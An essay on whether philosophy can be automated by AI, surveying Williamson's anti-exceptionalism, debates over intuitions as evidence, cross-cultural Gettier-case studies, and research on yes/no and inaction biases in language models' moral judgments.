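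Such statements are counterfactual conditionals, which concern what would be the case if something else were. Williamson (2007), in *Philosophical Knowledge and Knowledge of Counterfactuals*, describes someone in the mountains who sees a rock slide into a bush and wonders where it would have gone if the bush had not been there. She imagines the slope without the bush, and the rock bouncing down it into the lake. She could imagine the rock rising into the air, but by default her imagination follows what she has learned about how rocks move. Williamson thinks this is how she comes to know where the rock would have ended up.

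Williamson treats Gettier cases in the same way. Suppose that at three o'clock a woman reads the correct time from a clock that stopped exactly 48 hours earlier. An observer could judge that she doesn't know the time, and a reader who imagines the scene makes the same judgment. To show that the imagining matters little, Williamson used to tell lecture audiences that he avoided PowerPoint because his only PowerPoint presentation had been a disaster. Later in the lecture he admitted that he had never given one. His listeners had been in a Gettier case themselves, without having to imagine one, because they had a justified true belief that he had never given a successful PowerPoint presentation but had inferred it from a lie.

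*Armchair philosophy, metaphysical modality and counterfactual thinking* (Williamson, 2005) extends the account to judgments about what is possible or necessary. In standard logics, something is impossible exactly when a contradiction would follow if it were the case, so a person who can handle counterfactuals can also handle impossibility. Williamson has since clarified that he thinks a similar process leads to both judgments, not that people work out the conditional first and then infer the impossibility. The account is less convincing for possibility, because someone who imagines a scenario and finds no contradiction may not have looked far enough.

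He supports this view with an argument from evolution. Extra mental machinery uses resources, and people in the Stone Age presumably gained little from philosophy. It would therefore be strange if they had evolved a faculty for philosophy alone, and he writes that postulating one "looks like a scam".

The argument works well against a special faculty but less well against a separate skill. Pianists use ordinary hands, but they have a skill that years of typing would not produce. Williamson allows for this when he says that philosophers may have trained ordinary capacities in special ways. People also get more feedback on some judgments than on others. They constantly see how real rocks move and can correct their expectations. They get some feedback on their judgments about who knows what, since someone who trusts the stopped clock tomorrow will probably be late, but very little on the far-fetched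 cases that philosophers invent. So two judgments can come from the same capacity and differ in reliability, whether or not philosophers' training makes theirs more expert.

### From automating science to automating philosophy

*Automating philosophy if Timothy Williamson is correct*, an April 2026 post, applies Williamson's view to AI. The post argues that if developers can build AI systems that automate the natural and formal sciences, they can also build ones that automate philosophy, since otherwise philosophy would be exceptional. It gives two supporting reasons. Philosophy's methods overlap with those of the sciences, and Williamson holds that philosophy advances through small contributions from thousands of researchers rather than the visions of a few geniuses, so developers could set many copies of a system to work on separate parts of a problem. The author doesn't endorse the conclusion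 and tentatively thinks Wei Dai is more likely to be right than Williamson.

The inference from scientific to philosophical ability is sound only if the machine can automate *all* the sciences. Williamson claims that philosophy differs from the sciences no more than they differ from one another, but they differ a great deal. A system that proves theorems may be useless in a kidney clinic. Williamson could therefore accept that AI will master mathematics years before philosophy, just as it might master mathematics years before history. The inference also leaves out training, since philosophy would still lack agreed answers to train a system on even if its methods were ordinary.

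Commenters on the post disputed Williamson's claim about words and concepts. One found it much harder to distinguish parthood from our concept of parthood than to distinguish birds from our concept of birds. Another argued that a geometer can define points and lines and then move on, whereas philosophers have to use categories to study how categories are made. The post's author replied that other scientists also understand the world through words and concepts, and that philosophy differs at most in degree. That seems right, since physicists had to rethink what "simultaneous" means before they could accept relativity. But philosophers have to rethink their terms much more often, and that could matter for a machine that learns mainly from problems whose terms have settled meanings.

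### The missing formalization

Dai's main argument, also made in the comments, is that science and mathematics have partial formalizations and philosophy has nothing like them. For science he cites Solomonoff induction, an idealized recipe for prediction devised by the mathematician Ray Solomonoff in the 1960s. It considers every computer program that would reproduce the observations so far and gives shorter programs more weight. Roughly, if x is the record of observations, written as a string of zeros and ones, then

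M(x) = the sum of 2^(−length of p) over all programs p whose output begins with x,

and the probability that the next digit is 1 is M(x followed by 1) divided by M(x). No computer can carry out this calculation in full, but it says precisely what it would be to learn well from evidence. For mathematics Dai cites logic and set theory. They supply axioms from which mathematicians can derive almost all their theorems, and rules that a machine can check.

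Dai thinks that people could formalize science and mathematics because they understand the nature of those fields much better than the nature of philosophy. He thinks this understanding also helps them make faster progress in those fields and build AI systems that are good at them. He asks why people's understanding of philosophy lags so far behind if philosophy is just another science.

An anti-exceptionalist can reply that working chemists don't use Solomonoff induction, and that mathematicians did excellent work for more than two thousand years before set theory. So the lack of a formalization may show only that philosophy is, as Williamson puts it, "a very old science" but "still a very immature one". Parts of philosophy, such as the logic of knowledge, already have formal theories. But Dai's argument still has force for two reasons. First, formal rules in mathematics make possible the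 automatic checking that helps developers train models. Second, Solomonoff induction scores hypotheses by what they predict, and someone who claims that Smith lacks knowledge would make the same predictions about Smith, Jones and the coins as someone who denies it.

*AI doing philosophy = AI generating hands?* (Dai, 2024) compares philosophy with the hands in AI-generated pictures. Image generators then drew convincing landscapes but gave people six fingers. Good training pictures of hands were scarce, and Dai thinks good philosophy is scarce in the same way. But philosophy has no counterpart to the advantages of working on hands, which anyone can photograph, whose anatomy is well understood, and whose extra fingers a passer-by can spot. By 2025, Dai noted, generated hands had become much better, though leading models still miscounted the fingers in a picture he showed them. One commenter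 asked why general skill plus human evaluation wouldn't be enough, and pointed out that economic policies can also look good and be bad. Dai replied that people can probably recover from a bad economic policy. This is a reason to worry more about bad philosophy, but it does not show that philosophy is harder to judge. His larger worry, which he discusses in Forethought's *Could AI help solve philosophy*, is that AI systems' philosophical competence will lag dangerously behind their abilities in coding, mathematics and science.

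### Autonomy and experience

George Bealer defended an older form of exceptionalism. In *On the Possibility of Philosophical Knowledge* (1996), he asks whether philosophers can answer any questions that science cannot. His thesis of the autonomy of philosophy is that philosophers can in principle answer most of philosophy's central questions, so far as theory can answer them at all, without relying substantively on the sciences. In *Intuition and the Autonomy of Philosophy*, he pairs this with a thesis of authority, which says that when science and philosophy address the same central question, philosophy can usually support its answer more strongly.

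In the abstract of *A priori knowledge and the scope of philosophy*, Bealer argues that intuitions are evidence and that radical empiricists, who deny this, hold a self-defeating view, presumably because no experiment shows that only experience counts as evidence. He holds that intuitions can be evidence only if they are suitably connected to the truth, and that this connection must be necessary rather than lucky. Given that connection, he thinks philosophers can reach their answers by reflection.

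A link between ideal understanding and truth doesn't guarantee that actual people can work out what free will is. Bealer also recognizes a possible threat to his view from truths such as "gold is the element with atomic number 79". On a common view this is necessarily true, yet chemists had to discover it by experiment. Even if Bealer is right, his theses separate philosophy from physics but not from mathematics, which is also independent of experiment. An AI system that can do mathematics might be well placed to do philosophy of Bealer's kind, if it understands the concepts involved.

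A commenter on *Automating philosophy if Timothy Williamson is correct* argued, on different grounds, that nobody can mechanize philosophical thinking without first formalizing it, and that formalizing it requires progress on consciousness, which people can only begin to study by reflecting informally on their own consciousness. Descartes, for example, tried to doubt everything, noticed that he was doubting, perhaps by a sort of inner perception, and concluded that he existed. Another commenter objected that humans could advance philosophy without thinking by copying it from the internet of an advanced alien civilization. The first replied that the aliens would then have done the thinking.

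That reply is fair, but the demand for formalization is doubtful, because developers trained language models to converse without anyone having formalized conversation first. A narrower version of the objection is harder to dismiss. For some questions, such as what pain is or whether two people's experiences of red could differ, a person's own experience seems to be part of the evidence. A system without experiences would have to rely on other people's reports, much as a colour-blind scientist does when studying colour. It could still check those reports for consistency and work out what follows from them. Judging other questions, such as whether Smith knows who will get the job, requires no particular sensation.

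### What philosophy does for students

If philosophers use ordinary reasoning, practice in philosophy should improve reasoning elsewhere. Michael Prinzing and Michael Vazquez reviewed the evidence for this in *Does Studying Philosophy Make People Better Thinkers?* (2024) and found it inconclusive. Philosophy students do well on reasoning tests, but this may only be because philosophy attracts good reasoners. Students in the first week of an introductory course already scored well above the general population on a test of reflective thinking.

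In *Studying Philosophy Does Make People Better Thinkers*, Prinzing and Vazquez (2025) tried to separate the two explanations using survey records collected between 1990 and 2019 from 649,511 students, including 4,843 philosophy majors, at 804 American colleges and universities. Students reported their scores on the SAT, a college admissions test, when they arrived. Some later reported scores on the GRE and the LSAT, the admissions tests for graduate and law school. Students who graduated in 2010 or later also rated their habits of mind, such as curiosity and rigour, and their openness to other views, at the start and end of college. The researchers then compared the final results of students with similar starting points.

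| Measure | Philosophy majors compared with others, after adjustment | Rank of philosophy |
|---|---|---|
| GRE Verbal | 573 against 540 (0.48 standard deviations) | 1st of 57 majors |
| LSAT | 157 against 155 (0.35) | 1st of 57 |
| GRE Quantitative | no significant difference | 30th of 57 |
| Habits of mind | 0.24 standard deviations higher | 1st of 62 |
| Openness to other views | 0.21 higher | 6th of 62 |

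Students with higher verbal SAT scores were more likely to major in philosophy, and their odds were 57% greater for each standard deviation. The adjustment removes much of this selection effect, and a second analysis, which weighted students by their estimated probability of choosing philosophy, gave similar results. Prinzing and Vazquez also checked whether only the best philosophy students went on to take the later tests, and found no sign of it.

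The adjustment may not remove all selection effects. As the researchers acknowledge, the SAT has no section devoted to logical reasoning, so the philosophy students may have started with an advantage on the LSAT that the SAT didn't measure. Philosophy majors were also about three and a half times as likely as others to take the LSAT, and students who have planned on law school for years may prepare harder. People who choose philosophy may also be people whose reasoning would have improved anyway. With these reservations, the study is good evidence of a modest benefit to verbal and logical reasoning.

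Evidence that studying philosophy improves general reasoning is less useful to someone building an AI system, who needs to know whether general reasoning ability carries over to philosophy. Students with high verbal scores were more likely to choose philosophy, but that doesn't show they were good at it. In language models, though, skill at rating arguments does seem to rise with general capability. Mathematical scores on the SAT didn't predict who would choose philosophy, and studying philosophy didn't raise scores on the GRE's mathematical section. This is a slight reason not to expect a strong mathematician, human or artificial, to be a strong philosopher.

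### Mathematics as a test

The mathematical results of 2026 provide a test that doesn't depend on students. Weinberg counts 337 results on open problems in the manuscripts that OpenAI released, and the company put the average computing time at about three hours. If Williamson is right, some of this ability should carry over to philosophy, most clearly in logic and formal epistemology and gradually less in less formal areas, because he sees no sharp boundary where philosophy begins. Dai's view suggests that progress will stall roughly where formalization ends, and that systems will produce philosophy that looks better than it is for as long as nobody knows how to grade it. Those who think that philosophy needs felt experience should expect systems to fail mostly on questions about experience.

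There is little evidence so far. David Strohmaier, a philosopher and computer scientist at the University of Cambridge, reports in *AI for Philosophy* (2026) that there are no well-documented cases of an AI system solving a philosophical problem. This fits Dai's view, but few people have tried, and human philosophers don't often solve their problems in a way that others accept either. Weinberg points out that some philosophical questions have answers that can be found, such as whether an argument is valid or whether a principle is compatible with a given judgment. He expects AI to become good at these, because most philosophical "solutions" are conditionals. For example, *if* Smith lacks knowledge and Gettier's two premises about justification are true, the old definition of knowledge fails. Mathematical skill should help a machine establish such conditionals, but it is much less clear that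 it would help the machine decide whether Smith lacks knowledge.

Strohmaier is nevertheless optimistic that AI systems will drive a significant part of philosophical research. He expects this to make research capital-intensive, with better results for those who can pay for more computing. His prediction assumes only technology that leading laboratories already have. His main reason is that philosophical questions depend on one another across fields, so someone working on metaphysics may need results from semantics, epistemology and physics. No human can keep track of all these connections. AI agents could find the relevant claims in distant debates, put published theories into formal notation and search for counterexamples. He considers decision theory, formal epistemology and axiomatic metaphysics the most promising areas. In other areas, he thinks AI could at least establish which combinations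 of positions a reasonable person could hold.

Because fields of philosophy depend on one another, there is good reason to want machines that can read all of them, but mistakes can also spread between fields. A bad counterexample accepted in epistemology could distort conclusions in ethics. More computing does not always produce better philosophy either. In Drucker and Mahowald's longest runs, extra rounds soon stopped improving the definitions. Strohmaier's programme therefore needs better judges of arguments at least as much as more computing.

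The philosopher P. D. Magnus objects to such forecasts in *Philosophy and the robot overlords* (2026), a post on his blog News For Wombats. Philosophers care about the history of their subject, and they study Descartes by reading what Descartes wrote. Magnus argues that language models reflect the whole body of text they learned from and aren't built to attend to the exact words of an original. He thinks that if models wrote philosophy for other models to read, this concern with history would disappear and the result wouldn't be philosophy.

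Magnus admits that there may be a way around the problem, and a system that looks up the original text, as Pensatura is meant to, would be a first step. The objection also applies much more to some philosophy than to the rest. Gettier's argument, for example, mentions Plato but would work just as well if Plato had never written anything. Still, old texts are useful even to people who only want answers. *Metaphilosophy: History and Perspectives* (Vasilyev, 2019) reports that Williamson himself thinks philosophers read them partly to see the assumptions of their own time from outside.

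Magnus adopts historian of science Thomas Kuhn's idea that this concern with primary sources separates philosophers from scientists. But historians share this concern, and Williamson counts them as scientists. Comparing philosophy with history would therefore test exceptionalism better than counting solved problems. If a system excelled at mathematics and interpreted archives well but kept accepting bad counterexamples to definitions, that would be evidence that philosophy requires a separate ability. If it handled archives just as badly, the more likely explanation would be that philosophy, like history, lacks an answer key.

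## Intuitions as evidence in human philosophy

Philosophers can't check their theories against a set of known answers, so they need some other evidence, and many think that intuitions provide it. The intuition that Smith lacks knowledge in Gettier's case led philosophers to reject the definition of knowledge as justified true belief, though nobody had measured or observed anything. Whether an intuition should be enough to overturn a theory depends partly on what an intuition is.

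### Belief, inclination or seeming

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intuition* (2012) sorts accounts of intuition into three groups. David Lewis held the simplest account, that "our 'intuitions' are simply opinions". On this view, having the intuition that Smith lacks knowledge is just believing that he lacks it.

Paradoxes are a problem for the view that intuitions are beliefs. Most people find it obvious that taking one grain from a heap of sand leaves a heap. But anyone who keeps applying this principle as grains are removed will end up calling a single grain a heap. A philosopher who rejects the principle for that reason may still have the intuition that it is true without believing it, just as two equal lines in an optical illusion still look unequal to someone who has measured them.

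Peter van Inwagen, another metaphysician, suggests that some intuitions are tendencies that make a belief attractive without leading us to accept it. This fits the example of the heap, but it is too broad. Someone who would believe there is a dog behind her if she turned and looked is disposed to believe it, but she doesn't have an intuition that it is there. The epistemologist Ernest Sosa therefore counts as intuitions only dispositions that come from understanding the claim. Bealer objects that a person driving home in heavy traffic keeps all these dispositions while having no intuitions.

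Bealer thinks that an intuition is a distinct kind of conscious episode in which something seems true. His example is a law of logic, which says that denying that it is both raining and cold is the same as saying that either it isn't raining or it isn't cold. When someone first considers this law, it may seem neither true nor false, and then, after a moment's thought, it just seems true. Williamson, however, reports that when he considers a Gettier case, he notices only an inclination to believe the verdict. Introspection seems unable to settle this disagreement, since each man may be describing his own mind correctly.

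The choice between these views affects what counts as evidence. If Lewis is right, a theory that conflicts with intuition merely conflicts with something people believe, and a survey is a fairly direct way to find out what they believe. On Bealer's view, a survey answer may be only a guess or a hunch rather than an intuition. Even a sincere verdict might not count as evidence, because he thinks philosophy relies on intuitions in which a claim seems necessarily true.

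It is also unclear whether the evidence is the claim that Smith lacks knowledge or the psychological fact that people find this claim intuitive. If it is the psychological fact, someone has to explain why facts about people's minds reveal anything about knowledge. If it is the claim, a person without the intuition can reasonably ask why she should grant it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy combines the two. On its account, having the intuition gives a person some initial justification, which other reasons can defeat, for believing the claim, and the claim then serves as a premise. This matches Gettier's practice, since his premise was about Smith and not about readers' intuitions.

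### The case for intuitions

Philosophers seem to treat intuitions as evidence. The moral philosopher Judith Jarvis Thomson imagined a surgeon who could save five patients by secretly killing a healthy visitor for her organs. Most people judge that this would be wrong, and philosophers count that judgment against the theory that the right act is always the one that maximizes well-being. Similarly, one can deduce a flagpole's height from the length of its shadow and the angle of the sun, but the shadow doesn't explain why the flagpole is that tall. Philosophers count this against the theory that to explain something is to deduce it from laws of nature.

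Philosophers use intuitions as evidence, but that doesn't show that they should. The main argument that they should is that people seem justified in believing some things just because, on reflection, those things seem true. For example, people believe that nothing can be red and green all over at the same time. They also believe, without having measured anyone to check, that if Smith is taller than Jones, he is taller than anyone shorter than Jones.

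Defenders add that critics can't do without intuitions either. Anyone who argues that intuitions fail to justify beliefs needs a premise about what does justify them, and that premise must rest on intuition because no instrument detects justification. This argument works well against someone who rejects all intuitions. It gives less support to the verdicts about the surgeon and the flagpole, because a critic could trust a few general principles about evidence and doubt only verdicts on odd cases. The defence is also circular, since it relies on intuition to show that intuition can be trusted. Defenders usually reply that nobody can defend perception or memory without a similar circle. That is true, but someone who used a crystal ball to show that crystal balls are reliable could give the same reply.

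### The missing calibration

A laboratory that buys a new thermometer tests it against one that it already trusts. The philosopher Robert Cummins argued in 1998 that nobody can do the same for philosophical intuitions, and he concluded that we should dismiss them as "epistemologically valueless". His argument has two premises:

One argument against using intuitions as evidence in philosophy has two premises. The first is that a person is justified in trusting a source of evidence only if she has independent reason to think it reliable. The second is that nobody has independent reason to think that intuitions are reliable. If both premises are true, nobody is justified in trusting intuitions as evidence.

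Most critics reject (1). If every source of evidence needs a check from another source, then the second source needs one too, and eventually eyesight and memory also fail the test. Cummins wanted to discredit intuition, not every source of evidence, so (1) is too strong.

Premise (2) is in better shape. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy concedes that nobody can use their senses to find out whether an imagined person has knowledge or acts rightly. A weaker form of (1) would also escape the regress. Sight and touch check each other at many points, and people who misjudge distances bump into things. A source that faces such tests every day deserves more trust than one that never faces any, even if neither comes with a guarantee. Understood like this, the calibration objection is a matter of degree. It hardly touches intuitions about small numbers, which counting can confirm, and it bears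 heavily on the surgeon. (Agreement from a language model would not by itself supply the missing check, because the model learned from human writing.)

Gilbert Harman made a related objection to moral intuitions in 1977. Explaining a physicist's observations requires assuming certain physical facts, but people's upbringing can apparently explain why they condemn the surgeon, whether or not he really acts wrongly. Harman concluded that their judgment is not evidence about morality. Joel Pust replied that this inference needs a general principle, roughly that people may believe only what helps to explain their own experiences and other mental states. But the truth of that principle doesn't explain anyone's mental states, so by its own standard people may not believe it. A critic can still use a weaker principle, but will then have to explain why it doesn't also rule out beliefs about logic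 and the theory of evidence.

### Gettier cases in New Jersey and elsewhere

If several thermometers of the same make give different readings in one room, some of them must be wrong, and nobody needs a trusted thermometer to see it. Experimental philosophers, who study intuitions by the methods of psychology, looked for this kind of disagreement. (The Weinberg who began it is Jonathan Weinberg, not Justin Weinberg of Daily Nous.)

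In *Normativity and Epistemic Intuitions*, Weinberg, Nichols and Stich (2001) gave students at Rutgers University a story about Bob, whose friend Jill has driven a Buick for years, so he thinks she drives an American car. He doesn't know that the Buick was stolen and that Jill replaced it with a Pontiac, which is also American. The students had to say whether Bob really knows that Jill drives an American car or only believes it.

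| Students' background | Really knows | Only believes |
|---|---|---|
| Western | 17 (26%) | 49 (74%) |
| East Asian | 13 (57%) | 10 (43%) |
| Indian subcontinent | 14 (61%) | 9 (39%) |

The researchers had predicted the East Asian result. Psychologists had reported that East Asians classify things more by similarity and Westerners more by causes, and Bob's situation closely resembles ordinary knowledge. In another story, a falling rock rewires Charles's brain so that his temperature estimates are always right, but he doesn't know this has happened. Of the Western students, 32% said that he knows the temperature, compared with 12% of the East Asian students. When the story was changed so that a team of scientists sent by the elders of his community rewired his brain, the difference was no longer significant.

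Weinberg and colleagues also checked whether some students took "knows" to mean "feels sure" by describing a gambler who has a special feeling that a coin will land heads. Almost nobody in any group said that he knows it will. They concluded that a method that turns intuitions into rules for belief would produce different rules for different groups, with nothing to mark one set as correct. They suggested that a professor who appeals to "our" intuitions should have to say who "we" are.

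Sosa replied that readers add their own assumptions to a story. One reader may assume that Jill would only buy an American car, which would make Bob's belief better founded than it looks. Students who answered differently may therefore have been judging different cases. This is a reasonable defence of the students' intuitions, but it is uncomfortable for philosophers, who may also fill in one another's cases differently without noticing.

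The disagreement itself turned out to be doubtful. The two smaller groups had only 23 students each, and everyone read the story in English. Stich later joined a larger team for *Gettier Across Cultures* (Machery, Stich and colleagues, 2015), which surveyed 521 people in Brazil, India, Japan and the United States in their own languages. In one story, Paul telephones a hospital and learns that it has admitted a patient with his wife's name. The patient is a stranger, but Paul's wife happens to be in another hospital. The main analysis covered the 245 people who understood the stories and thought the characters' beliefs were justified, as a Gettier case requires. Including people who doubted the justification made little difference to the results.

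The results depended on which answers people could choose from. When they could say either that a character knew something or that the character only felt that they knew it, between 65% and 95% of people in each country chose the second answer in each of two Gettier cases. When the options were "knows" and "doesn't know", most Bengali speakers said that the characters knew. Machery and colleagues suspect that the usual Bengali word for knowing, *jáná*, sometimes means something closer to believing.

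In *The Gettier Intuition from South America to Asia*, Machery, Stich and colleagues (2017) then tried Paul's story at 24 sites in 17 languages and analysed 2,230 people's answers. On the contrasting question, roughly 70% to 90% denied that Paul knew at every site except one, where the sample was only 21 Bedouins in Israel. The sites did not agree on the plain question. Most participants in France, Italy, Iran and Lebanon said that Paul knew, most in Britain, China and Brazil said he didn't, and about half of the sites had no clear majority.

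The wording of the contrasting question may lead people to the philosophers' answer, but it can't be the whole explanation, because in the four-country study people chose that answer far less often about a man looking at a red table in good light. It seems that people in many cultures can draw the distinction Gettier relied on, and that the everyday word for knowing doesn't always express it. The *Registered Replication Report*, a study of 4,724 people in 19 regions, also suggests that the effect is real. Participants were 1.86 times more likely to attribute knowledge in ordinary cases than in matched Gettier cases, though the size of the difference varied from story to story.

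In 2008 Swain, Alexander and Weinberg reported that people's judgments about knowledge depend on the order in which they read cases. One case described Charles, whose brain injury makes his temperature estimates always correct, though he is unaware of the change. People were less willing to say that he knows the temperature if they had just read about a clear case of knowledge, and more willing if they had just read about a clear case of ignorance. A real insight into knowledge shouldn't depend on what one read a minute earlier. But *The Stability of Philosophical Intuitions* (2019) describes failed attempts to replicate the result.

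After reviewing many such studies, Knobe (2021) concluded that intuitions are surprisingly stable across both groups and situations. Machery and Stich replied, in Daily Nous' *Philosophical Intuitions and Demographic Differences*, that he had chosen his studies selectively and that a wider sample shows a lot of variation between groups. A good example for their side comes from the philosophy of language. Suppose the man called Gödel stole his famous theorem from someone called Schmidt. Experimenters have repeatedly found that Americans and East Asians differ over which man "Gödel" then refers to. So the evidence no longer supports a general claim that intuitions vary with culture, and each case has to be tested separately.

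### Whether philosophers use intuitions at all

Herman Cappelen, a philosopher of language, thinks both sides share a mistake. In *Précis of Philosophy without Intuitions*, he argues that philosophers don't characteristically rely on intuitions as evidence. If he is right, surveys of intuitions test a method that philosophers don't use. Max Deutsch defends a similar view in *The Myth of the Intuitive* (2015). Both base their claim on close reading of well-known philosophical texts, where they find that arguments, not intuitions, support the verdicts. Gettier's paper gives their claim some support, since he backs his verdict with a remark about whose coins make Smith's belief true.

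John Bengson replied that many of these texts contain phrases that plausibly refer to intuitions, and that a writer can argue for a verdict and also treat its intuitive appeal as a reason to accept it. The second point seems decisive in Gettier's case. His remark about the coins supports the verdict only if it matters for knowledge that a belief and its truth have different sources. Gettier doesn't argue for that, and his readers accept it because it seems right. Arguments have to stop somewhere in every field, as Deutsch could reply, but it still matters whether equally careful people would stop at the same judgments, whatever those judgments are called.

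### Philosophers as expert judges

Some philosophers think surveys of students are as irrelevant to their theories as polls of the public are to theories in physics. They argue that training makes a philosopher's judgments more reliable than other people's.

Eric Schwitzgebel and Fiery Cushman have tested whether philosophical training makes moral intuitions steadier. In a 2012 study, they gave professional philosophers familiar types of moral dilemma and found that the order of the cases affected their judgments about as much as it affected non-philosophers' judgments. The order also influenced which general moral principles the philosophers later endorsed.

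*Philosophers' Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise, and Reflection* (Schwitzgebel and Cushman, 2015) compared philosophers with academics from other fields. One task was the trolley problem, which asks whether someone may save five people from a runaway trolley by causing the death of one. Another was a version of a puzzle about a disease that threatens 600 people. People tend to prefer a programme that will certainly save 200 of them to a gamble, but they tend to prefer the gamble when the same programme is described as one under which 400 will certainly die. Philosophers were no less influenced than the other academics by such differences in wording or by the order in which cases were presented.

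The experimenters made some participants wait and encouraged them to consider different versions of the scenario or other ways of describing it, but this didn't reduce the effects. The effects were also no smaller among people who said they already knew the problem, had settled opinions about it or were experts on it. It is hard to imagine a fairer test of the defence for these two scenarios, but both are about life and death, and philosophers' intuitions about knowledge might be more stable.

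Some evidence suggests that philosophers have a narrower kind of expertise. Daily Nous' *Philosophers, Concepts, and Cognitive Biases* describes research in which philosophers were better than psychology students at suppressing inferences that a word usually prompts but the context rules out. Yet they were no less prone to a related bias that this skill should have protected them from. Miguel Egler argues that experiments can support at least one instance of the expertise defence, and it may be best to make that defence case by case.

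A more modest reply is that philosophers are experts in argument, not in verdicts. They are good at seeing what follows if Smith lacks knowledge, or at finding the hidden moral premise in the argument about Aunt Dahlia. Schwitzgebel and Cushman's results don't contradict this, and it fits the evidence that studying philosophy modestly improves verbal and logical reasoning. But if a verdict is unsteady, any conclusion that depends on it is unsteady too, even if the argument is good. The 2012 results are also awkward for this reply, because experts in argument should be good at weighing cases against principles, and the philosophers' principles shifted with the order of the cases.

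### Machery's proposal to give up some questions

In his 2017 book *Philosophy Within Its Proper Bounds*, Edouard Machery argues that people's judgments about the kinds of cases philosophers use are too unreliable, and vary too much between people, to support conclusions about what knowledge, free will or personal identity must be. The cases tend to be strange and to separate features that normally go together, which makes people's judgments about them less dependable. Machery sees no better way to answer such questions, so he thinks philosophers should drop them and instead study and improve the concepts people actually have, partly by experiment.

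The Gettier data illustrate his reasoning. In the 24-site study, Machery and colleagues found no difference between men and women, but conscientious people were less likely to share the philosophers' verdict. The effect is large enough that if 80% of the least conscientious people deny that Paul knows, only about 60% of the most conscientious do. Nobody can say why conscientious people should be better or worse judges of knowledge. Machery and colleagues infer that everyone should suspend judgment if there is no reason to prefer one group's judgment over the other's.

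This seems too quick. In the example, most people in both groups give the same verdict, and the groups differ only in how large the majority is. The same study also found that people who did well on a short test of reflective thinking, in which the obvious answers are wrong, were more likely to agree with philosophers. That is at least some reason to prefer one group. (It isn't a strong one, since people who are good at spotting trick questions may simply have recognized another.)

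Machery's principle about suspending judgment also needs support. It is a claim about what people ought to believe, and if it rests on intuition, Machery is relying on the kind of evidence he attacks. He can reply that he doubts only verdicts on strange cases, and that people rely on his principle daily, for instance when two equally good witnesses disagree. But disagreement over some cases gives no reason to doubt verdicts on which there is no known disagreement. His conclusion about whole areas of philosophy therefore depends on how typical the tested cases are, which Knobe disputes.

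His advice is most plausible when a question depends entirely on a far-fetched case. Many people have the intuition that a person would survive the transplant of her brain into a new body, but nobody has had the chance to test how well people judge such cases. Few philosophical questions depend on a single case like this, though. Someone who suspends judgment about the transplant can still ask which theory of survival best fits ordinary cases of sleep, injury and memory loss, and can revise principles and judgments about cases in light of each other. Those ordinary cases may not settle the question, but they are a reason to keep working on it for now.

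## What a language model's verdict on a thought experiment shows

Suppose a language model answers, as most philosophers do, that Smith doesn't know who will get the job. It isn't obvious what this answer is evidence of, because it has at least four possible explanations, and each makes different predictions.

| What the verdict may be | What a tester should then find |
|---|---|
| A report of what people say | It matches surveys, even where the public and philosophers disagree |
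| A report of what philosophers wrote | It matches the literature on famous cases and becomes erratic on new cases with the same structure |
| An effect of later training on feedback | It differs between versions of one model from before and after that training |
| An independent judgment about the case | It changes when a relevant feature of the case changes, and otherwise stays put, even in unpublished cases |

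A verdict is "independent" if it depends on the features of the case and not on the case's resemblance to a text that already included a verdict. An independent verdict can still be heavily shaped by human writing, as a philosophy student's verdicts are. The four influences can also mix, so the tests show which one dominates.

The surveys of human intuitions provide a way to test whether a model's verdicts only reflect common opinion. When asked plainly whether Paul knew that his wife was in hospital, most participants in France said yes and most in Britain said no. If a model's verdicts only reflect common opinion, they should therefore differ between French and English.

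### How closely models agree with people

*Can Machines Philosophize?* (2025) describes language models as mainly retrospective, because their outputs reflect the distribution of views in the text they learned from. If they only reflected those views, their verdicts should match human ones fairly well, but the evidence is mixed. *Large-scale moral machine experiment on large language models* tested 52 models on dilemmas about whom a self-driving car should spare. The larger models' judgments were close to human ones, although updated versions were not reliably closer. Some of this agreement was on easy preferences, such as sparing people over animals and more lives over fewer, which all four explanations would predict. In *Human Realignment*, Engel, Hermstrüwer and Kim (2025) found a pronounced mismatch between GPT's decisions and those of human subjects on the trolley problem and similar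 dilemmas.

*Large language models amplify human biases in moral decision-making* (Cheung, Maier and Lieder, 2025) compared the responses of four models (GPT-4-turbo, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Llama 3.1-Instruct) and a representative sample of 285 Americans to 22 dilemmas. Thirteen were moral dilemmas, such as whether to assist a suicide, and nine set self-interest against the common good. In the moral dilemmas, the models favoured doing nothing more strongly than the people did, whether or not acting meant breaking a moral rule. They showed the same preference when the choice was whether to quit a hated job that helps many people. According to 404 Media's *Fine-Tuning LLMs For 'Good' Behavior Makes Them More Likely To Say No*, people chose the altruistic option in such cases about half the time. The models also chose it about half the time when it required action, but 99.25% of the time when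 it meant leaving things as they were.

In a second experiment, with 474 people, most of the models also leaned toward answering "no", so rewording a question could reverse their advice. A third, with 491 people, used everyday dilemmas from Reddit. The gap between answers to a question and to its opposite averaged 4.6 percentage points for people and ranged from 9.8 to 33.7 for the models. A model with this bias might answer "no" both when asked whether someone should leave a meeting to help a roommate and when asked whether they should stay.

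Many moral philosophers think that doing harm is worse than allowing it, so a preference for inaction in the moral dilemmas is a mistake only if they are wrong. (It is harder to justify extending this preference to keeping one's job.) But answering "no" both to a question and to its opposite is a mistake on any moral theory.

Other researchers have found similar effects. *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) tested whether models tend to agree and found that they tend to answer "no", whether that expresses agreement or disagreement. Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, found that relabelling "Case 1" and "Case 2" as "(A)" and "(B)" could change models' answers, and concluded that earlier findings about models' moral judgments cannot be upheld.

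### Separating the verdict from the form of the answer

Those models are old by now, but newer ones have the same kind of problem. Huang (2026), in *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, put 20 moral dilemmas to ten more recent models in 1.35 million trials. Each dilemma offers a choice between following a moral rule and breaking it for the greater good. Let p₊ be how often a model endorses breaking the rule when "yes" expresses that endorsement ("Do you approve?"), and p₋ how often it does so when "no" expresses it ("Do you oppose?"). Then

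stance = p₊ + p₋ − 1

pull = p₊ − p₋

Suppose a model answers "yes" 20% of the time when asked whether it approves of pulling the lever, and "yes" only 10% of the time when asked whether it opposes pulling it. The first result alone suggests that the model condemns pulling the lever, while the second alone suggests that it has no objection. Here p₊ is 0.2 and p₋ is 0.9, so the stance is 0.1, which is close to indifference, and the pull is −0.7, toward the word "no". Huang measured a pull of this size in Claude Sonnet 4.5 with reasoning switched off, after balancing the order of the options.

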